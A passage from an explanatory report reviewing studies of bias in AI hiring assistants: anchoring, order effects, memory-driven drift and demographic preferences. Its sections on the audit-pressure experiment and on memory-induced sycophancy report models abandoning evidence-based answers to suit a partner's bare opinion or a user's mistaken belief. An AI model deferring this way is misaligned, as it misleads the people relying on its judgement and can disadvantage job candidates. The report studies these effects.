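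The experiment also had no neutrally worded advertisement, so the table can't show whether the talk of polish lowered Black candidates' scores or the talk of diversity raised them. A companion experiment, in which the same models played job seekers and rated their interest in each advertisement, suggests that both happened. When the prompt gave no race, average interest was 8.18 for the inclusive wording and 7.45 for the "fit" wording. When it described the job seeker as Black, interest was 0.30 points higher for the inclusive wording (8.48) and 0.57 points lower for the "fit" wording (6.88). Describing the job seeker as White had almost no effect.

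A parallel test on sex compared 20 advertisements that used words such as "competitive" and "decisive" with 20 that used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 6.72 for the competitive set and 7.53 for the collaborative one. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a gap that could be due to chance. Women therefore scored 0.13 below men for the competitive set and 0.42 above them for the collaborative one. However, the two sets advertised different jobs, such as sales strategist and patient care coordinator. Most of the gap for women remained when the models saw the descriptions without the job titles, but the descriptions still revealed the type of job, so the models may have responded partly to that.

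These results are hard to apply to Nadia because the models rated how well a job suited a person, as a job board does when it decides which vacancies to show someone. A sensible careers adviser might well steer a Black job seeker towards an employer that promises to guard against bias, and hesitate over one that wants recruits to mirror its existing culture. Neither choice would be a judgement of the job seeker's ability. Steering people this way could still do harm, since they can't apply for jobs they never see, but it differs from marking down someone who has already applied.

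The prompts also gave almost no information about the candidate apart from race, and included the sentence "No other background is provided," so the model had little else to base a rating on. Real résumés contain much more information and seldom state race, so the effect in ordinary screening is probably smaller, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge. It may not disappear, though, since Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic details about a company to a screening prompt could bring out differences by race and sex.

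The logistics company advertised for a "high-energy manager for a close-knit team", and the study gives it a reason to test its own model with and without that phrase. The company can't predict from the study which candidates would lose out.

### An old score in the file

Recruiters often mention a score, such as "I gave him 8 out of 10" or a rating from an earlier round. Even a meaningless number can anchor people's judgments. In a classic 1970s experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

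*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in models grading texts unrelated to hiring. The researchers took 20 texts of decent quality, including summaries, computer code and short stories, and had eight models grade each one from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some requests contained only the text and the grading criteria, some also said that the text was a revision, and some added an attempt number and an earlier score as well. The researchers picked the earlier scores at random from below the pass mark, so they carried no information about the text. Of the 192,000 evaluations attempted, 185,271 produced a usable score.

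Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the request included an earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its grades by an average of 0.71 points, GPT-4.1 by 0.41 and Llama 3.3 70B by only 0.03. As a result, the share of passing grades fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1.

A lower grade may be justified, because the models couldn't know that the earlier scores were random, and a human marker who learned that a colleague had failed an essay might reasonably judge it more harshly. But that marker should react more to a 1 than to a 3.9, which is nearly a pass. On one creative-writing task that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1 gave the text 5.00 with no earlier score and about 4.36 with one, almost regardless of whether that score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9, which is hard to defend as weighing evidence. On a summarisation task, however, GPT-4.1's grade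 rose by roughly a quarter of a point for each point in the earlier score, so the pattern doesn't hold for every task.

It is also uncertain whether the score itself was responsible. The requests that included a score also mentioned an attempt number, and a third attempt may suggest that the text is weak. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that another experiment, with an irrelevant number in the score's place, would be needed to separate these explanations.

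Another part of the study is closer to shortlisting, because the model had to choose a label and people had already established the right answer. It used 441 cases from a system that checks whether marketing messages comply with the rules. An older model had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it assessed them from scratch, but only 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. The researchers then attached a wrong label to each of the 219 cases that the older model had got right. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without the label, and it switched to the wrong label in 17 of those 167, or about 10%.

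An instruction to disregard the earlier result prevented the loss of accuracy on the compliance cases but didn't help on the one grading task where the researchers tried it. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased the shift on that task.

In a hiring system, the equivalent of the wrong label would be an old "reject" still attached to a candidate's file. If a hurried recruiter at the logistics company had wrongly rejected Nadia two years ago, that label could make the model more likely to repeat the mistake. An earlier score of "8 out of 10" would probably raise Daniel's assessment, but the study didn't test this because every earlier score it used was below the pass mark.

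Evaluative wording can also anchor a model's score. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes an experiment in which models scored candidates from summaries that combined factual statements with one evaluative sentence. The researchers varied only the name on each résumé, then examined the tenth of cases in which the evaluative sentence varied most between names in how much initiative it credited to the candidate. Changing the name moved the score by two points or more in 7.2% of these cases when models scored the original résumés, 15.2% when they scored the full summaries, and 33.9% when they scored the evaluative sentence alone. In the full summaries, the evaluative sentence evidently outweighed some of the facts. No racial group consistently gained or lost.

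A model wrote those sentences, not a recruiter. But if a recruiter's remark has already influenced a summary, a second model that scores the candidate from that summary may give its favourable wording too much weight.

### A bare opinion

The experiments on the order, the advertisement and the old score make it reasonable to worry that a recruiter's remark might also change a model's assessment. They can't show how large that effect would be, because none of them involves a person who simply says which candidate they prefer. Two other experiments from 2026 are closer to that situation.

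In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models small pools of candidates, typically five, and asked them to pick the best. One candidate had the right education, experience and skills, and the others each lacked one of the three. The researchers then added a chief executive's recommendation to a weaker candidate's file. All four leading models they tested chose the best candidate less often. Accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 8.5 for GPT-4o, 20.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42 for Gemini 3 Pro.

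In a separate test, Tang and colleagues added irrelevant text to the weaker candidate's file. This also reduced accuracy, by 29 points for DeepSeek-R1, 10.5 for GPT-4o, 19.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9 for Gemini 3 Pro. For the first three models, praise from a chief executive reduced accuracy little or no more than the irrelevant text did. For Gemini 3 Pro, the praise had a much larger effect, but this result calls for some caution because the model's accuracy on the unaltered files ranged from 56.5% to 91% across the different tests.

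The endorsement mattered only when the candidates were close. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o with weaker candidates who met just one of the three criteria, the effect disappeared and accuracy stayed at about 99%. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that models answering factual questions often abandoned a firmly held answer as easily as a loosely held one. These findings may not conflict, because a note in a file is a milder challenge than a user who objects to an answer and names another. Nadia and Daniel are close enough for such a note to matter. However, the note would not come from the person using the model, and a chief executive's recommendation could contain real information about the candidate.

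The cleanest test of how models respond to an opinion given without reasons comes from accounting. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine current models estimate items in a company's accounts, such as the money it should set aside for unpaid bills. In each case, the documents supported one figure. After giving its estimate, the model received a message from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank or the client's finance chief. The sender called the estimate too high or too low and asked the model to reconsider, but gave no evidence. A control message contained only a request to confirm or revise the figure.

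The six models from OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude families lowered an estimate to suit someone inside the audit firm in only 10 of 538 trials. They raised estimates more often, in 25% of trials when the partner called the estimate too low and 19% when the colleague did, compared with 4% after the control message. The finance chief had no clear effect on them in either direction. In these accounts, a higher estimate means lower reported profit, which auditors regard as the cautious choice.

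Individual models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate to suit the partner in 2% of trials and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50%. Two smaller open-weight models mostly did as the partner wished, whether the partner wanted a higher or lower estimate. Gemma 4 lowered its estimate in all 38 trials in which the partner asked for a lower one, and Qwen3.8 did so in 43 of 48. An employer that switched to a cheaper model from the same developer could unknowingly get a far more deferential assistant.

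The results also varied by account. For the GPT-6 and Claude models, three of the six accounts produced nearly all of the upward revisions, and it isn't clear why. Wang set out only to record what the models did.

Models were less likely to change their estimates to suit the sender when the message hinted at a reward. In some trials, the partner hinted at a promotion for the human auditor whom the model was assisting, or the finance chief hinted at a job. Across the nine models, estimates moved the way the sender wanted in 52 of 1,484 such trials, compared with 194 of 1,484 when the message ended with a routine remark about a meeting or an office move. Many models responded to the hints by referring the matter to someone senior. Models may therefore be better at resisting pressure that looks improper than at discounting an ordinary comment from a colleague, such as "I liked Daniel".

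The models probably look better in auditing than they would in hiring, where no widely known professional rule sets how much weight to give a recruiter's liking for a candidate. Under professional auditing standards, a client's opinion is not audit evidence, and none of the nine models gave way significantly when the client asked for a lower figure. The standards do treat a partner's comment as a legitimate part of the work, and the models differed in how they responded to one. A recruiter is more like the partner than the client, because the recruiter works for the employer, has authority over the task and often knows something the model doesn't.

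It is also unclear which choice a model would treat as cautious in hiring. It might stick to the advertised requirements, which would protect Nadia. Or it might treat wrongly rejecting someone as the safer error, as many recruiters do, because they see the results of a bad hire but not of turning away a good candidate. In that case, a recruiter who expressed doubts about Nadia might change the assessment more than one who praised Daniel.

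## What happens when a hiring assistant learns a recruiter's preferences?

If a recruiter's cue appears only in the current request, its effect can end with that request. A hiring assistant with memory can apply the cue again months later, when the recruiter has forgotten it and is filling a different job.

Suppose the logistics company hired Daniel, and the assistant stored the shortlist, the recruiter's remark that he seemed "a better fit" and the decision to turn Nadia down. The following spring, the company needs a manager for a second warehouse, and the recruiter enters little more than a job title and a town. The assistant looks up what this recruiter has wanted before and uses it to fill in the rest.

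### How a past choice becomes a requirement

*Hierarchical Long-Term Semantic Memory for LinkedIn's Hiring Agent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn's assistant stores what it learns about recruiters. The memory forms a tree, with hiring projects as the leaves, the recruiters who ran them as branches and the employer's account as the root. For each project, a language model condenses the recruiter's activity into labelled facts (such as "location: SF Bay Area"), questions with ready-made answers, and a summary. It then combines the notes from all of a recruiter's projects into notes about the recruiter, reconciling contradictions and sometimes dropping details that rarely recur. When the recruiter starts a new project, the assistant queries these notes in ordinary language and uses the answer to update the job's requirements.

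The merging step turns events into preferences. The recruiter chose Daniel over Nadia, and "prefers managers who already know our stock-control system" is an inference from that choice. Several other inferences also fit, because Daniel had managed a smaller team, played in the recruiter's football league and was a man. A longer history helps only if some candidates in it have one of these traits without the others. If everyone the recruiter shortlisted knew the system and was a man, you can't tell from the record which of the two mattered.

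In an interview for Stack Overflow's *Inside LinkedIn's cognitive memory agent for agentic personalization* (2026), Praveen Bodigutla, who leads the memory work at LinkedIn, said the assistant stores recruiters' direct feedback on candidates, draws on their activity in LinkedIn's ordinary search tools and carries preferences over to similar roles. Where the employer's access rules allow it, recruiters who hire for similar roles at one company can share what the assistant has learned, so a new recruiter starts with an outline of the company's priorities. This should save newcomers a good deal of time, but it could also make one recruiter's habits the default for a colleague who doesn't share them.

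The assistant cites the past actions behind each preference it infers, so a recruiter can check where the preference came from. A control for telling it to forget a particular preference was still in development when Bodigutla spoke in August 2026.

### What developers hope to gain

Recruiters repeat themselves, and their stated requirements don't always match what they want. For example, a job advertisement may require candidates to live in a particular city when the recruiter would happily take someone who works remotely. An assistant that learned this from the recruiter's decisions would save time and show the recruiter good candidates whom the stated requirement excludes.

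Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to build an assistant that learns a recruiter's preferences in *Procedure Inference as Memory*. They simulated 30 recruiters with five hiring projects each, and ran every recruiter through five versions of a 14-day period. Each project had requirements for workplace type, location, skills, seniority and visa sponsorship. The assistant had to work out from the recruiter's decisions which requirements were strict and which were flexible. When a candidate declined an approach, the simulated recruiter relaxed one particular requirement if it was still strict, and the simulation hid this change from the assistant.

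The assistant stored each event with links to the events that led to it, and a language model then wrote a "procedure", a short set of rules for interpreting this recruiter. A procedure might state, for example, that the recruiter is strict about location until somebody declines, and flexible afterwards. To score a procedure, Bodigutla and colleagues used it to predict whether the recruiter would reject each candidate or take them forward:

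agreement = decisions predicted correctly / all decisions

The researchers used this score to choose among procedures that GPT-5.4 had written. In a second version, they used it as the reward for training a smaller open model to write better ones.

In the later days of the simulation, an assistant without memory needed 58 to 63 turns of conversation a day to find enough acceptable candidates, while one with GPT-5.4's procedures needed 37 to 42, a reduction of 34% to 39%. A plain search through old conversations reduced the number of turns by about as much. Storing linked events used 69% less text than giving the model the full history, and it was the best method for recognising flexible requirements when a recruiter's projects resembled each other.

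These are benefits for the recruiter, and the score measures nothing else. If a recruiter turned down qualified women, a procedure that predicted those rejections would score higher than one that didn't. The simulation can't show whether this would happen, because its candidates had no sex or race and the researchers didn't measure fairness. But location and visa status can be proxies for race or national origin.

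A high score also doesn't mean that the assistant has understood the recruiter. One learned procedure agreed with 93.1% of decisions in a search for a designer. It correctly treated location as flexible, but it also took the simulated recruiter's changes to the visa and seniority requirements to mean that these had become flexible, when both were still strict. Bodigutla and colleagues could spot the mistake because they had written the simulated recruiter's hidden rules. Nobody has a list of a real recruiter's rules to check against, and the recruiter may not know them either.

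The assistant also often named a preference when it should have said it couldn't tell. In ten cases where the record didn't show which requirement had been relaxed, it declined to answer in six with the trained procedures and in only three without any procedures.

### When the history leans towards men or women

In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2026) tested how a hiring assistant's memory of a recruiter's past choices affects which candidates the recruiter sees. They used Bias in Bios, a public collection of short professional biographies labelled by occupation and sex. From it they created 10,000 job postings, which they divided among 1,000 simulated recruiters. For each posting, they drew 4 to 10 people from the relevant profession, shortlisted one, and added that choice to the recruiter's history. The choice depended on how well the biography matched the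 profession and on the profession's ratio of men to women.

GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-nano, then acted as the recruiting agent. They summarised the recruiter's history, wrote a personalised query and expanded it into a job description. A separate matching model found the 20 biographies closest to that description, and GPT-4.1 ranked them using the recruiter's history. Gharat and colleagues switched these steps on and off in seven experiments to find where bias entered.

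The table gives the share of attention that men would receive from someone reading down the list, with the rest going to women. The candidate in position r gets a weight of 1 / log₂(r + 1), scaled so that all 20 weights add up to 1. First place gets about 14% of the attention and last place about 3%.

| How the agent searched | After search, history favouring men | After search, history favouring women | After re-ranking, history favouring men | After re-ranking, history favouring women |
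|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 83% | 61% | 84% | 51% |
| Without memory, forced to find ten men and ten women | 53% | 52% | 58% | 40% |
| With memory, but no mention of sex in the query | 61% | 37% | 68% | 30% |
| With memory, including candidates' sex | 61% | 26% | 69% | 21% |
| With memory, after removing explicit signs of sex from histories and biographies | 55% | 39% | 56% | 40% |

The effect of re-ranking is easiest to see in the balanced search, where both kinds of recruiter started with ten men and ten women in almost the same order of prominence. After GPT-4.1 re-ranked the lists using each recruiter's history, men's share of attention differed by 18 percentage points between the two groups. With full personalisation, the difference was 48 points.

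Part of that difference is unrelated to memory. In the first row, where the search ignored the recruiter's history, men's share was already 22 points higher for recruiters whose histories favoured men, probably because these histories came mostly from professions with more men in them. Gharat and colleagues also didn't re-rank any list without using the history, so they can't separate its influence from GPT-4.1's own assumptions about each profession. Memory didn't always make the lists more lopsided. For recruiters whose histories favoured men, men's share was lower with full personalisation (69%) than with none (83%).

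The agent's written notes are stronger evidence. GPT-4.1 classified 73% of the summaries of recruiters' histories as favouring or disfavouring one sex, and 60.5% of the personalised instructions mentioned a preference about sex, though no simulated recruiter had expressed one. The recruiters' picks had followed the sex ratio of each profession, so a recruiter could shortlist mostly men in a male-dominated trade without preferring men, but the agent often described that pattern as something the recruiter wanted.

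Gharat and colleagues also counted how often a list ranked a candidate below a worse-matched candidate of the other sex. With full personalisation, this happened more often after re-ranking in 77% of cases for candidates of the sex that the history didn't favour.

The researchers tried to correct this by removing explicit signs of sex from both the histories and the biographies. Re-ranking then hardly changed men's share of attention, although the search itself still produced a difference of 16 points. The ranking problem still grew in 57% of cases. The scrubbed biographies retained words such as "actress" and "husband", and the matching model could pick up less obvious proxies. In a real file, a women's football team or a gap for maternity leave might also indicate a candidate's sex.

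The measured benefit of personalisation was that the top five candidates were more similar to people the recruiter had shortlisted before, with an average similarity of 0.52 against 0.41 without it. But similarity to past choices is a poor measure of usefulness if we are worried about those choices. The experiment used GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models, and nobody seems to have repeated it in full on a newer one.

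### Correcting the notes or the way a model uses them

*Memories That Discriminate*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, also tests a hiring agent in several workflows. It finds that bias can enter and spread at various steps even if the underlying model has had safety training, because an agent can draw a biased conclusion from notes that contain no stereotyped phrase that a filter could catch. The paper proposes Fairness Regulation Learning and a version that takes account of the task. Both add fairness instructions while the agent is working to try to change how it uses the notes, without editing them.

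This kind of instruction may need to change as the memory grows. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an assistant, using six models and three memory systems. The user asked exam-style questions, some of which included a prejudiced story, such as one that blamed a setback on a group's supposed faults. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the assistant make decisions about people who differed only in a characteristic such as race, age or religion. Some decisions involved predicting a salary or scoring "cultural fit".

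Differences between the groups grew as the stories accumulated, and prejudice about one characteristic affected decisions involving other characteristics. A fixed fairness instruction helped a little at first, then less as the exchanges continued. Attaching a fairness tag to each exchange before storing it cut the build-up by more than half.

Tagging may work less well on a recruiter's history. Ma and colleagues' stories expressed prejudice in words, however politely, that a model could tag. A record that someone shortlisted Daniel and rejected Nadia contains nothing objectionable, and any bias would appear only across many such records.

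### Does a longer history make models more agreeable?

Memory may also make an assistant more sycophantic in general, even if it contains nothing about particular candidates. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) had 38 people at US colleges use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, both with and without the participants' chat histories. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

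A short profile based on a participant's conversations, similar to the notes a hiring assistant might keep, raised sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout didn't change significantly with the profile, but became 25% more sycophantic with the full conversations. Its sycophancy also rose by 15% with made-up conversations unrelated to the participant, so some of the effect may come from input length. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either the profiles or the participants' conversations.

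Jain and colleagues also found that a model's explanations of political topics took on the user's point of view more when the model could accurately infer the user's politics from the history. Similarly, a hiring assistant that has correctly identified a recruiter's preferences may be more likely to write assessments that suit them, though nobody has tested this.

An AI assistant can be more likely to adopt a user's mistakes when it works from notes on a past conversation than when it has the whole conversation. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a related question in a new session. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases when it had the whole earlier conversation. With notes from three commercial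 memory systems, it switched in 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of cases. On science and medical questions, the rate stayed below 4% in all conditions.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame what the notes leave out. Mem0, the system with the worst result, kept an average of 1.3 short notes per moral conversation. These recorded the user's belief but tended to omit the assistant's objections, so it made almost no difference whether the assistant had originally supported the user or disagreed. But when the user had admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

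Suppose the recruiter had said that Nadia would find the job too small, and the assistant had replied that nothing in her application suggested it. A memory system that works like Mem0 might keep only the recruiter's doubt. If Nadia applied for the second warehouse, the assistant would retrieve that doubt but not its own reply.

The questions in this experiment had accepted answers, but there may be no accepted answer about which of two good managers to hire. When the user had been right, accurate notes also moved models from a wrong answer to the right one in 72% to 87% of moral cases. An employer that deleted its assistant's memory would therefore lose good information too.

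Ideally, the assistant would tell which of its notes bear on the current decision. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate skill from finding the right note, and current models are often poor at it. In its tests, when a plausible but mistaken memory preceded a factual question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer the memory suggested 52.3% of the time, compared with 24.3% without the memory. A memory that describes the user as an expert can have a similar effect. In *PersistBench* (2026) cases of this kind, models repeat the user's earlier opinion even though it is clearly wrong. A hiring assistant would probably store similar facts about a recruiter, such as "fifteen years in logistics recruitment".

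### How a small preference can grow

The studies of hiring agents with memory mostly cover a single search, but in practice the recruiter's choices from one list can influence the next. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what might follow.

A recruiter accepts 60% of the candidates from group A and 50% of those from group B, though the two groups are equally qualified. The assistant begins by recommending equal numbers from each. After every round it sets each group's share of the next list in proportion to the acceptances in the round just finished. If A's current share is s, its next share is

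0.6s / (0.6s + 0.5(1 − s))

The odds of showing someone from A rather than B therefore grow by a factor of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 each round. They start at 1 and reach 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49 after five rounds and 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.19 after ten.

| Rounds completed | Group A's share | Group B candidates in a list of 20 | Candidates the recruiter accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 55% |
| 5 | 71% | about 6 | 57% |
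| 10 | 86% | about 3 | 59% |

The recruiter's preference stays the same throughout, but the share of accepted candidates who come from A rises from about 55% in the first round to 88% after ten updates.

A's share keeps growing because the assistant counts acceptances. A group that appears more often collects more acceptances, which make it appear even more often. If the assistant used acceptance *rates*, A's share would rise once, to 55%, and stay there. If it counted acceptances from all past rounds instead of only the latest one, A's share would be about 60% after five rounds and 63% after ten, and keep rising slowly.

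The model also assumes that the assistant can tell the groups apart, at least through proxies, and that the recruiter's standards don't change. If recruiters came to prefer the kind of candidate the assistant kept showing them, the drift would be faster. LinkedIn's assistant doesn't follow the rule in the model. In the Stack Overflow interview, Bodigutla said it doesn't yet give more weight to preferences that a recruiter expresses repeatedly, though the team is looking into doing so.

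The drift would be smaller if the assistant explored, that is, deliberately showed some candidates whom the history doesn't favour in order to learn about them. The *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that systems trained on past hires tend to choose from groups with a proven record, and cites a comparison in which such systems improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Suppose the assistant in the model filled a fifth of every list at random from all qualified candidates, half of whom belong to each group. A's share would then level off at about 66%, which is an improvement but still well above half.

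Fixed criteria would stop the difference between the groups from growing. If the assistant ranked people only by job-related criteria the company set in advance, two equally qualified groups would keep equal shares of the list whatever the recruiter had chosen before, though the recruiter would still accept more people from A. The company would lose some of the time that personalisation saves, and it would have to keep learned preferences from getting back into the criteria.

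A hiring assistant could keep a preference it inferred from a recruiter's past choices even after the records of those choices are deleted. Bodigutla mentions discarding activity after six months or a year, since the assistant has by then condensed it into longer-term notes.

A recruiter in this position would have little reason to suspect bias, because nobody gave the assistant a biased instruction and every list contains qualified people. The recruiter likes slightly more of the candidates each time, so the assistant appears to be improving. A developer who measured its agreement with the recruiter would reach the same conclusion. InfoQ's *Designing Memory for AI Agents* (2026) reports that LinkedIn keeps human validation in the recruiting workflow, but a list will probably look right to a recruiter whose own taste shaped it.

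LinkedIn attaches citations to inferred preferences, which could show the recruiter at the logistics company that a preference for managers of small teams came from choosing Daniel. The recruiter could then reject the preference, but the citations wouldn't show which applicants it had kept off the list. To find them, somebody would have to run the same search without the memory and compare the results.

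## What biases do models show without any cue from the recruiter?

A model may favour Nadia or Daniel before the recruiter has said anything. Researchers look for this with the same matched-candidate test that Bertrand and Mullainathan used on employers. The test is much easier to run on a model, because researchers can clear its context after each answer. The same model can then assess both versions of a résumé thousands of times with no record of its earlier answers.

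Studies disagree about which way models are biased when the recruiter gives no cue. This baseline is useful to know because any effect of a cue comes on top of it.

### Who comes out ahead

The best-known early result showed bias against women and Black candidates. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three retrieval models, which match résumés to job descriptions by meaning. They put 120 first names on more than 550 real résumés and had the models rank them for over 500 job listings, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024). The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and Black-associated names in 9%. They favoured male names in 52% and female names in 11%. They never favoured Black men's names over White men's, and they favoured Black women's names over Black men's in 67% of comparisons and the reverse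 in 15%. Checking only race or only sex would have missed how badly Black men did. These figures measure how often one group ranked ahead of another, not by how much.

In newer tests, language models that read applications and choose between them mostly favour women. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models 700 job descriptions from 70 professions, each with two CVs from the matching profession. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so a model that ignored names would choose men and women equally often even if one CV was stronger. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases, and all 22 favoured women. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and alternated which label stood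 for the woman, the difference disappeared.

The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. In 63.5% of cases, the models chose the candidate whose CV came first. Men and women came first equally often, so the two results together imply that a woman won about 70% of the time when her CV came first and about 43% when it came second. A recruiter who pastes in Daniel's CV before Nadia's, perhaps because Daniel is the favourite, may give him an advantage without expressing any opinion. Anyone who then saw the model choose Daniel could easily mistake the effect of order for deference to the recruiter.

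Language models wrote all of Rozado's CVs, and the two in each pair were similar in quality. A name might matter less if one candidate were clearly better. But employers often end up with two finalists as closely matched as Nadia and Daniel.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the current generation, for racial and gender bias, using paired résumés for 6,007 real US job postings. Only one model favoured White-coded names, and it also favoured male-coded ones. Models that favoured Black-coded names tended to favour female-coded names too.

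Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, added disability to the comparison. They built artificial résumés for 177 occupations that together cover nearly half of US employment. A short block near the top of each one stated the candidate's gender, race and whether they reported a disability. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates, who also differed in education, experience and skills. The researchers could therefore estimate how much weight each characteristic carried:

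log(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (differences in qualifications) + λ × (difference in order)

For the 20 fully trained models, β was 0.119 for women, 0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. If two candidates were equally qualified, a woman would beat a man about 53 times in 100, a Black candidate would beat a White one 52 times, and a disabled candidate would beat a non-disabled one 48 times. The advantage for women was about as large as that of an extra year of education. All 20 models favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but they varied in how they treated disability.

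Human employers behaved quite differently in the experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison. They gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants and 41% fewer to disabled ones. The contrast on race depends on the benchmark, though. Kline and colleagues tested very large US companies and found a gap of only about 9%.

To see where the models' preferences came from, Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models before and after alignment, here meaning all training after pre-training. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disability penalty grew to two and a half times its earlier size. However, the effect of qualifications, which had been almost zero before alignment, also grew, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier level. Relative to the effect of qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only modestly,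 and the disability penalty shrank.

The training data may explain why disabled candidates did worse. One of the model families, Olmo 3, has fully public training data. Among its safety examples, those that supported the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than the equivalent examples about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This fits the results, but the researchers didn't test the explanation by retraining a model on more balanced data.

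The results differ again when models estimate salaries. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 2,484 résumés twelve identities, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated what each candidate should earn, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Differences by race varied from model to model.

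These identities included descriptions as well as names and pronouns. One candidate appeared both as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Keita and colleagues used a sample of 300 résumés to separate the effect of the name and pronouns from that of the descriptions. Wording associated with men raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tested, while a man's name and pronouns clearly raised it in four. In those four, the name and pronouns accounted for between about a third and three-fifths of the gap.

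Men often earn more for comparable work, so a model that predicted the market accurately would estimate higher salaries for men even if it didn't rate them as better workers. But if the logistics company based its offer to Nadia on such an estimate, she would still be paid less.

### Why the results conflict

| Test | Signal of group | Task | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | First name | Rank résumés by closeness to a job | White and male names |
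| Rozado | Name | Choose one of two CVs | Women |
| Rozado | Name | Score each CV alone | Women, by a negligible margin |
| Wang and colleagues | Explicit statement | Choose one of two résumés | Women, Black candidates and non-disabled candidates |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns and wording | Estimate a salary | Men |

The conflict may have more to do with the type of model than with its age, although the retrieval study did come first. Retrieval models do a different job, measuring how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues gave the same task to several generations of language models, starting with GPT-3.5, and found only one that favoured White names. Alignment probably matters as well, given how much it changed the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

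The task can change the result even when the model and the CVs stay the same. When Rozado had the models score each CV alone from 1 to 10, women scored only negligibly higher than men overall, and no individual model showed a significant gap. A forced choice between two similar candidates doesn't allow a tie, so even a slight preference can decide it.

But scoring candidates separately isn't always safer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle social and cultural clues. The models departed further from the fairness ideal when they scored candidates and drew up a shortlist than when they compared candidates directly. The ideal differed between the two tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a shortlist can turn a small difference in scores into a larger difference in outcomes. Suppose two groups' scores each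 follow a bell curve, with averages a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If the employer shortlists the top 10% of all candidates, the shortlist will include about 10.9% of the higher-scoring group and 9.2% of the other. The lower-scoring group's impact ratio, its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, is then about 0.84.

Models also respond to signals of gender other than the candidate's name. Rozado's result grew when the CV stated the candidate's gender, and in the salary experiment the descriptions had an effect of their own. An employer who deletes the names but leaves "understanding people manager" in place removes only part of the signal. Asking the model to disregard gender may not be enough either. One such instruction made no significant difference in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tested Japanese-style résumés.

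The task has the most direct support of the three explanations, because Rozado changed it while using the same models and CVs. Keita and colleagues also suggest that the output a study measures may explain some of the disagreement, though they didn't test this. Nobody seems to have varied the model, the task and the signal in one experiment. The logistics company would learn more from testing its assistant on its own task than from any of these averages.

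### A preference for machine-written applications

A model's preference may also depend on who or what wrote the application. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. They removed each opening summary and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The same model then chose between its own summary and the original.

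After adjusting for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary, the researchers found a self-preference bias of 67% to 82% in the larger models. This is how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the person's, so a bias of 82% means the model chose its own about 91 times in 100.

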